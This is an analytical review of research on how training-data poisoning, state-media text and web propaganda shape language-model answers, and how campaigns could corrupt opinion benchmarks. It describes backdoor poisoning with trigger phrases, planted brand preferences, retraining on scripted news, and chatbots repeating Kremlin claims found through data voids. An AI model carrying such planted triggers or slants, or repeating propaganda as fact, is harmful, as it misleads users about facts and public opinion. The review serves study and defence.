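A much-cited result from 2025 seems to suggest that a tiny campaign could control a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities planted documents in the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. With 250 planted documents, but not with 100, the models learned to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared while behaving normally otherwise.

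The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest, but affecting them did not take more planted documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

This doesn't mean that 250 articles can change a model's opinion on immigration. Frequency matching suggests why. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else, the planted documents supply everything that follows it, however large the rest of the corpus is. But many other documents already discuss immigration. If there are 100,000 of them, 250 planted articles make up about 0.25% of the total, and doubling the number of other documents roughly halves that share. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

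A trigger is also easier to hide than a changed opinion, because a tester who doesn't know the phrase will see nothing unusual, while anyone who asks about immigration can notice the change. In a related experiment by the same team, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted response. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of documents would stay constant for larger models or more complex behaviour.

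Obscure topics fall somewhere between the two cases, because a campaign's pages have little competition there.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned data could change a model's preferences without a trigger. They trained models on web text that included a small amount of material favouring one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They then gave the models pairs of statements identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and counted how often the models assigned a higher probability to the version favouring the promoted company. The table shows the results for their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, before and after post-training on example answers.

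| Planted share of pretraining text | Favoured company wins, before post-training | Favoured company wins, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest amount of planted text had a clear effect before post-training. One possible reason is that few web pages compare these companies so directly, so there was little other text to offset it. The measure is also sensitive, because a statement wins a comparison even if it is only slightly more probable. A hundred times as much planted text raised the shift only from 11 points to 19.

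Preferences between car makers are very different from political propaganda. Other researchers ran a closer test by further pretraining a model on Chinese state-scripted news.

Honest advocacy can also affect what a model learns. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 edits in which volunteers added sourced passages about animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia pages. The researchers fine-tuned one small model on 118 of these passages and another on 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. The first model had 32% lower perplexity on the animal welfare text, meaning it predicted the text better.

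They also fine-tuned the same kind of model on both sets together and estimated how much each passage affected its predictions. In each of five training runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare were all the volunteers' edits. For other questions about the same organisations, only about half of the top ten were. The influence was therefore specific to the topic, and it did not depend on a special phrase.

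Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how models handle its subject. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a model learns from such passages when they make up a large part of its training data. The edits supplied at least half of the fine-tuning text, but would be a tiny share of a real pretraining corpus. The perplexity test also seems to have used the same passages the first model was trained on, although they are described as held-out text in the summary of the paper. Any other writing on animal welfare might have had the same effect. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says to users.

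### What post-training changes

Political opinions can enter a model during pretraining or post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined samples of the training data for three openly documented model families, including Olmo 3. Software classified an average of 5.4% of pretraining documents as left- or right-leaning, compared with 2.5% of post-training documents.

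Post-training data contained less political text than pretraining data, but that text was more one-sided. In the pretraining datasets, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The ratio was 6.3 to one in Olmo 3's example answers, and 4.5 to one in the comparisons of better and worse answers that developers used next. These are ratios of documents, not people, and they aren't evidence of a campaign.

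Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. To measure those positions, they asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides, in many wordings. The average correlation between data and models was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo 3, it was already 0.91 before post-training, rose to 0.96 after training on example answers and fell to 0.93 at the next stage.

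Olmo 3 took the same side on each issue at every stage, but with varying strength. The example answers took a stronger position than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. Pretraining therefore seems to have set the direction of the model's political positions, while post-training mostly made them stronger or more consistent. This comparison covers only one model family because the other two lacked suitable post-training data.

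With only eight issues, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.91 runs from 0.59 to 0.98. A bigger problem is that the positions in the pretraining datasets were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, which makes it hard to tell which data caused which opinions. A model's answers would probably correlate even with a dataset it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues do not claim that changing the data would change a model's positions by a corresponding amount.

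Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers on the Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. This may be because post-training data contain little about such specific cases but often touch on broad subjects such as the environment.

Post-training can also weaken what a model learned earlier. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, it reduced the planted shift in preference from between 11 and 19 points to 2 or 3. In the largest model, no measurable shift remained when the planted text lacked labels marking it as questions and answers. Yet the post-training data came from the same Olmo 3 collection that seems to have strengthened the model's political positions. The two results are compatible if post-training reinforces positions that its examples share and weakens those that they don't mention. The largest model in the experiment was small by current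 standards, so it is uncertain how much of a planted preference would survive in a commercial chatbot.

Training on ratings can also turn a divided opinion into a one-sided answer. Suppose that raters approve of answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and that the model gives A with probability *q*. Its average approval is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

which is highest at *q* = 1. Pretraining on a 70–30 split gives the lowest penalty to a model that says A 70% of the time, but training for approval rewards a model that always says A. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its earlier version, so the change is seldom complete.

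Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' confidence matched their accuracy, but that post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, systematically broke this match. This training may also help explain why models that imitate survey respondents tend to overstate the most common answer.

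## Evidence that propaganda has changed chatbot answers

A chatbot can repeat propaganda because its model learned it in training, or because its search tool found it when a user asked a question. Retrieval is fairly easy to test. A researcher can ask about a recent false story and look at the pages the chatbot cites. Influence through training is much harder to show, because the companies behind commercial chatbots don't publish their training data, and outside researchers can't retrain the models without the propaganda to see what changes.

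*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the training problem in six studies, five of them about China. Each study has weaknesses, and the argument depends on how well the six fit together.

### Official wording in a Chinese corpus

The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had identified as following central government scripts. They added nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the wording of these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl.

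To compare two documents, they scored the overlap in five-word sequences from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. The threshold is low because a crawled page often contains adverts and other unrelated text. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of these pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

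About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia. But they counted state media documents by matching text and Wikipedia documents by matching web addresses, which misses copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia text in the same way as for state media, 0.13% of documents matched. By this fairer comparison, the state media share is still about 12 times as large.

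Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matches were passages within a page, not reprints of whole articles. The researchers think this is mainly because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every known state news site would therefore leave most of this wording in the corpus.

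A match shows where the wording probably came from but not whether the writer agreed with it, since people may use an official phrase because they believe it or because their employer expects it. The count also misses a lot of state influence because the two collections contain only part of what the government scripts or selects.

Even so, the highest rate is large enough to matter when judging which view has majority support. If 24% of the documents on a subject were coordinated, then under the earlier formula for contaminated data, a view would need more than 62% of all documents before anyone could be sure that most of the remaining documents supported it.

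### Phrases that commercial models complete

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic may use different data or filter it more strictly. For the second study, the researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending nearly matched the original.

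The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The researchers chose repeated phrases that a model was likely to memorise, so these percentages are not estimates of how much state media the models learned from.

Official language is formulaic, so the researchers checked whether a model could complete the state phrases without having been trained on them. They counted how many different endings followed each opening in CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, many of which seem to be copyright notices and disclaimers. The state phrases were therefore harder to predict, and very likely appeared in the models' training data. But they may have come from any of the sites that repeat official wording, so the test does not show that a developer used state newspapers.

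### Retraining a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed a model's training. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese text, on three different sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
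- general web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and trained all the copies to follow instructions in English. They asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a model that had received only the instruction training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If a copy's answers were chosen 50% of the time, the documents had not changed how favourable it was to China.

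After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China almost 80% of the time. Retraining on unscripted articles or general text also made the answers more favourable to China, but less strongly. When asked in Chinese, the original model and the one retrained on general text called China an autocratic country. The model retrained on unscripted news answered that China was not autocratic and described a hybrid system, while the one retrained on scripted news called China a democracy.

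The contrast on that question is unusually clear. When the researchers asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, all four models answered yes, at least to some extent. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so many of the changes could be small.

Scripted news affected answers in simplified Chinese the most, followed by those in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many of its characters. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

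This is good evidence that scripted news can cause a model to give more favourable answers, and that it has a larger effect than other news from the same newspapers. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a commercial model. Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text to offset the new documents, which came last, when training tends to have more influence. Translating the instruction training into Chinese weakened the effect, and commercial models receive far more post-training, which could weaken it further.

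### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language it was originally in. On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

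The researchers repeated the comparison with models as judges. The answer to the Chinese question won more often for the larger models (84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus) than for the smaller ones (68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 72.6% for GPT-3.5). Models can misjudge, but correcting the results with a sample of human judgements made little difference.

The fifth study used questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. But the researchers estimate that only 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations in WildChat opened with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of these requests were for help with writing, such as a school essay, and only about 30% sought information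 or an opinion. Writing help could still spread official wording, because people may submit or publish the text.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They selected 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live, because each country's media were likely to supply much of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

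In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or less so. The pattern mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese and when they used other measures of media freedom. It generally disappeared when they asked about China or the United States in the same 37 languages, so some languages probably don't produce more positive answers about everything.

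The judges had to choose the answer more favourable to the country, which is not quite the same as the one more favourable to its government. About a quarter of the questions were about named politicians, including opposition leaders where there were any, and praise for an opposition leader could also make the country look good.

Press freedom also tends to correlate with factors such as wealth and the amount of text online. A poor country with a controlled press may have few web pages in its language, and the government may have written many of them because few other organisations can afford to publish. The comparison can't distinguish this from deliberate control of the media. In a smaller test about vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health institutions influence models in a similar way, so the mechanism doesn't depend on censorship or bad intentions.

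### Other explanations for the language gap

Only the Llama experiment shows that state media changed a model's answers. The bilingual tests changed only the language of the question, so they show that language affects the answers, but not why. The corpus search and the phrase test are evidence about what was in the training data, and the comparison of countries shows a correlation.

One rival explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China's government than people who write in English. A model that learned from their honest opinions would also give more favourable answers in Chinese. The third set of documents in the Llama experiment gives this some support, since general Chinese web text made the answers more favourable even after the researchers had removed pages resembling state media. But censorship also shapes what remains on the web, so the general text isn't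 an unbiased sample of honest opinion.

The researchers' best reply is that scripted news had a stronger effect than general text or unscripted news. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, which patriotism alone would not explain. Neither finding shows whether state media accounts for most of the gap in commercial models or only a small part of it.

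Post-training is another possible cause. Developers may have trained their models more thoroughly in English than in Chinese, or taught them to be careful about criticising certain governments. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one criticising China's leader or Thailand's king. A rule learned in post-training could cause such refusals even if the training data contained no state media, but censored text in the training data might also cause them.

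A position that a developer builds in would probably appear in every language. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, in both English and Chinese. The American models were more favourable to China mainly in Chinese, which fits the influence of Chinese training text better than a deliberate policy. It would also fit uneven post-training, since a model with less post-training in Chinese would keep more of what it learned from the web. In that case, the training text and the uneven post-training would both contribute.

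State control of the media has probably made some commercial models' answers more favourable to governments, but the size of the effect is unknown. This can happen without any plan to influence AI, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to do so in the past.

### Newer models

By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, developers had retired most of the models it tested, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports that all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the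 press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

The new tests differ from the old ones in ways that could affect the results. A panel of six models judged most of the answers, and the researchers left out questions that a model had refused to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results for DeepSeek cover only the questions it answered in both languages.

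Measuring only the gap between languages can also miss a model's overall slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap (its Chinese answer won only 59% of the time) because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared models within each language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. A developer could also close the gap without removing state media's influence, for example by making a model equally favourable in every language.

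Messing reports that the newer models complete far more of the state media phrases from memory. Part of the increase probably comes from changes to the test, although larger models also tend to memorise more. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. An answer counted as a match if the expected ending appeared anywhere in it, so longer answers had more chances to match. Comparing state media phrases with ordinary web phrases within the same model is more reliable, and the newer models still completed the state media phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

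### Two audits of Russian propaganda

Most tests of Russian propaganda have examined finished chatbots that can search the web. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*.

Alyukov and colleagues ran a test a month later and got a very different result. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

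The questions partly explain the difference. Three of the 13 were about well-known claims that reputable media had covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and these never led to a Pravda citation. But five questions came from NewsGuard's report. The chatbots answered those five 160 times in total, so even if all 21 supportive answers had been to those questions, the rate would have been only 13%.

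Differences in scoring probably explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as supportive only if it confirmed the false claim. They say NewsGuard also counted answers that mentioned a claim but warned that it was disinformation. They also say NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and some of the extra ones may have performed worse.

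The 5% figure is also less precise than a rate based on 416 independent answers would be. Most chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time, so the repeated sessions added little information beyond the 13 questions. Adding one question that every chatbot got wrong would have raised the rate from 5% to about 12%. The test is good evidence that these chatbots usually rejected well-known Kremlin claims in April 2025, but it can't establish a general error rate.

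### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots should cite Pravda in answers to many kinds of question if Russia had successfully groomed the models, but only where better sources were lacking if data voids were responsible. The chatbots cited Pravda in 9% of answers to NewsGuard's questions and in about 12% of answers to questions about very specific claims that only Pravda sites had carried, such as the number of American biological laboratories in Armenia. They never cited Pravda on the well-covered topics, which fits the data-void explanation.

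However, the explanations are compatible, because a campaign can publish the bad source that a chatbot then uses because of a data void. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. That is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a campaign that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them.

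The results for individual chatbots complicate the data-void explanation. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. It may have used other sites, learned the claims in training or guessed. Guessing is plausible because Gemini's answers to the same question differed 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

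The study also provides little evidence about whether Pravda has influenced models through training, because the chatbots it tested had access to search and many Pravda articles were too recent for the models to have learned from them. DFRLab's audit of a Meta model had the same problem with dates. The lack of evidence for grooming through training in early 2025 is therefore not good evidence that it will fail with later models.

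### Audits from 2026

Later audits have also produced very different figures. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models. The researchers took 50 claims from ten articles by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them. The models failed about 17% of the time, or about 48% if using the claims without naming their source also counts as a failure.

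GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports even higher rates. GDI, which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers.

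| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims spread by Pravda | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda claims, both well known and obscure | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
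| GDI, October 2026 | The same | Presenting the claim as true | about 20% and 34% |

These figures suggest that data voids remain a serious weakness, although they do not show that chatbots became worse between 2025 and 2026, because the questions and the chatbots changed. In one example, GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral gave several kinds of answer to this same question, including one that reported no evidence for the claim and one that stated it as fact.

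GDI also tested whether the sites were responsible by blocking 191 of them from Claude's search results. They appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, from 10 without the block to 13 with it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Other sites may also have carried the same claims, so blocking the best-known sources didn't necessarily remove those claims from the results.

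Some tests in 2026 were more reassuring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. According to its headline, the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The German broadcaster NDR found Pravda citations in answers to only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, although the German Pravda site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

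Citation counts can overstate or understate propaganda's influence on chatbot answers. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers, but its leading sources included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda. An answer can cite such a source for an accurate fact or to dispute its claims. GDI also found that one of Claude's two search methods produced no citations, so counting links would miss some of the pages Claude used.

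Nobody has a reliable figure for how often ordinary users see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. It multiplies the share of people who use chatbots for news by the population, treats the result as a number of visits, and then uses Google searches to estimate how many of those visits concern Ukraine. Each step adds uncertainty, and people may not ask chatbots about the same subjects they search for. Alyukov and colleagues expect exposure to be rare, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. Their reasoning is plausible for Pravda's obscure stories, but they had no data on real use either.

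### What the two routes do to majority signals

None of these studies asked a chatbot what most people think and compared the answer with a survey. Waight and colleagues instead measured whether answers were favourable to a country or its leaders. Suppose a model's answers are evenly balanced in English and mostly favourable in Chinese. With that same gap between languages, the Chinese answers may be closer to the majority view if 80% of people in China approve of their government, but are further from it if only 40% do.

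Most of the matching documents in the training data came from outside known government and news sites, which shows how official wording can come to look like widespread agreement. A model that learns from them may give a government's view in its own words, with no source that a reader could check. State control therefore probably distorts what models learn about public opinion, but no one has measured the distortion.

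Propaganda is easier to trace when it comes through retrieval, because readers can often see which pages a chatbot used. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claims presented those claims as part of "conflicting reports". This can make a story from a single operation look like one side of a real disagreement. Claude's answer about Volnoye avoided this by stating that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the same ministry. It treated those reports as one source, which is necessary for judging majority opinion accurately.

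Questions about public opinion may be especially exposed to the retrieval problem. Pollsters have never asked most populations about most subjects, so a search for what people in a region think may find no survey. If a campaign has published an invented percentage, its page may be the only one with an answer. The audits of obscure news stories suggest that some chatbots would repeat the number, but researchers have not yet tested this directly.

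## Benchmarks that use the majority view as the standard

A benchmark can detect a chatbot repeating an invented opinion figure only if the benchmark's own figure comes from a better source. The best-known opinion benchmarks, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, use survey answers that pollsters collected directly from people. Publishing more text on the web doesn't change those answers, so the criticism that web campaigns corrupt the majority standard applies fully only to some other types of benchmark.

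A benchmark's standard is exposed if a campaign could change it, and corrupted only if a campaign has changed it. Whether it is exposed depends on where the benchmark gets the majority view.

| Source of the majority view | Example | How a campaign could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA | Only by getting fake respondents into the survey |
| Forum verdicts | Reddit's AmITheAsshole | Fake comments or votes |
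| Paid annotators | The training data of Delphi, a model that judges ethics | Only by getting its own workers hired |
| Open online votes | Chatbot Arena, which ranks models | Rigged votes |
| Election results | A presidential election | Only by changing how people vote or how officials count |
| AI models that stand in for people | A simulated citizens' assembly | Indirectly, through the models' training data |

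The strongest evidence is for open online votes, where researchers have changed rankings in simulations. For most other types of benchmark exposed to corruption, the evidence shows only that it is possible.

### Surveys and the representativeness score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers gave each question to a model and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer, and averaged the following score over all the questions:

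representativeness = 1 − *WD* / (*N* − 1).

*N* is the number of possible answers, not counting refusals. *WD* is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move. The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

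The score takes the order of the answers into account. Suppose the options are, in order, "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", and everyone chooses "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. The two models would score the same if only wrong answers were counted.

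High scores are fairly easy to get. If people split 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% across the four options, a model that gives 0%, 50%, 50% and 0% scores 0.90, although it leaves out the answers of 30% of the public. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an even split of 25% per option was from the real answers to 59 Pew questions. That even split would score about 0.81 on OpinionQA's scale.

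This baseline helps explain a strange result from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For similarity to political moderates, text-davinci-003, one of the more advanced models, scored 0.705, while OpenAI's small model ada, which had no post-training, scored 0.822. Ada may have spread its probabilities more evenly. Text-davinci-003 often gave nearly all the probability to the view that dominated in certain groups. For example, it assigned more than 99% to approval of Joe Biden.

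On most topics, the language models of 2023 disagreed with the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans disagree with each other on climate change. Post-training had moved the models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's opinions.

Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating OpinionQA as a target to maximise. Matching a group's views may be undesirable if those views are racist, for example, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

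Newer models have been tested on surveys from many more countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used the same score in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, with 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked each model to state the percentages instead of reading its probabilities. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because the questions, populations and way of asking all changed.

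The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and was furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Its score for China was 0.817 when Liu and colleagues asked in English and 0.850 when they asked in Chinese. Across all eight models, switching to Chinese raised the average score for China from 0.812 to 0.837.

That result bears on whether models' more favourable answers in Chinese are closer to public opinion in China than their answers in English, a question Waight and colleagues left open. On the World Values Survey's questions, the answers in Chinese were slightly closer. However, the survey covers many subjects besides politics, and people in China may not answer every question candidly.

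### How a corrupted standard reverses a ranking

Suppose that 40% of a population hold view A and 60% hold view B, but a benchmark takes its standard from web posts. If everyone posts equally often and a campaign for A adds fake posts until they make up a fifth of the total, the standard becomes 52% for A and 48% for B. Model X gives a 42/58 split and model Y gives 55/45. With only two answers, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the difference between their figures for A.

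| | Score against true opinion (40/60) | Score against the corrupted standard (52/48) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Model Y | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Model X is much closer to what people think, but the benchmark ranks model Y first. A developer who used the benchmark to choose between them would pick model Y, which gets the majority view wrong.

The ranking reverses when the standard rises above 48.5%, the midpoint between the two models' figures for A. If the standard starts at 40%, a campaign must supply about 14.2% of all posts to raise it that far, and 16.7% to bring the two views to a tie. The benchmark can therefore rank the models in the wrong order while its data still show the correct majority.

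A campaign on one subject would have little effect on a benchmark that covers many. In the example, the gap between the models moves by 0.20, from 0.13 in favour of X to 0.07 in favour of Y. If this happened on one question out of 1,498, the gap in their overall scores would move by only about 0.0001. The danger is greater when someone reports scores for a single topic or when a benchmark has few questions.

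### Forum verdicts

On the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole, users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and others reply with a verdict and reasons. Researchers use these verdicts to test models' moral judgement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work typically reduced each discussion to one label, based on either the most upvoted comment or the majority of comments.

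Only users who choose to comment or vote affect either label, so neither measures majority opinion in any wider public. A comment may also collect the most votes because it appeared early or was funny.

A label can also be based on only a small number of verdicts. Russo and colleagues kept the full split of opinion instead of a single label, and their final 1,618 dilemmas average 32 verdicts each. If 18 people think the writer was in the right and 14 disagree, five fake comments are enough to reverse the majority. If the label is based on the top comment, a few purchased votes might be enough to change it.

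The forum is vulnerable to manipulation, but none of these studies documents a campaign there. PeakMetrics did find bots on Reddit in discussions of immigration enforcement. But few people have a reason to manipulate the verdict on a stranger's quarrel with a sibling, and uneven participation is probably a bigger problem than fraud.

Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did so. For the GPT models, the average difference was 25 percentage points. The difference was small when nearly everyone agreed, but about 34 points when people were evenly divided, often because a model gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", almost every time. With only 32 verdicts each from people and the model, chance alone would produce a difference of about 10 points on an evenly divided dilemma, so it can't explain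 most of the gap.

The way researchers ask for a verdict also affects the result. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put 2,939 of the forum's dilemmas to four models and then changed the wording. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, within the range of 4% to 13% that changed when the same question was repeated. Retelling the story from a different point of view or without the forum's jargon changed 24.3%.

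Changing the instructions had the largest effect. When the researchers moved them to a different part of the prompt or asked for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. A small difference between two models' scores could therefore come from the format of the test.

The models also tended to blame the writer more when van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a remark that most people the writer had talked to thought the writer was at fault. A false claim about the majority could therefore shift a verdict even if the benchmark's own data were sound.

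#### When the model and the benchmark share a source

Developers train language models on a lot of Reddit text, including this forum, so a model may already have seen the discussion it is tested on. Russo and colleagues used posts from after the training cut-off, rewrote them in neutral language and discarded any that GPT-4o-mini still recognised as coming from the forum, which left only 7.2% of the rewritten posts. These steps make it hard for a model to recall a particular discussion, but it can still judge a new one the way the forum generally would.

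If a campaign had distorted that shared source, a model would score higher on the benchmark by reproducing the distortion. In the earlier example, a model that had learned the corrupted 52/48 split perfectly would score 1.00 on a benchmark with the same split, while a model that reported the true 40/60 split would score 0.88. If the benchmark used true opinion instead, the first model would score 0.88 and the second 1.00.

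Better training would make this problem worse, because a model would score higher the more accurately it reproduced the corrupted source. Comparing the model with the benchmark could never reveal the error, so somebody would have to check both against an independent source, such as a survey.

Training data can misrepresent majority opinion even without a known propaganda campaign. Xu and colleagues found that models' answers about US Supreme Court cases matched the documents in training corpora rather than the opinions of survey respondents. The models would have scored well on a benchmark built from those documents, but not on one built from the survey.

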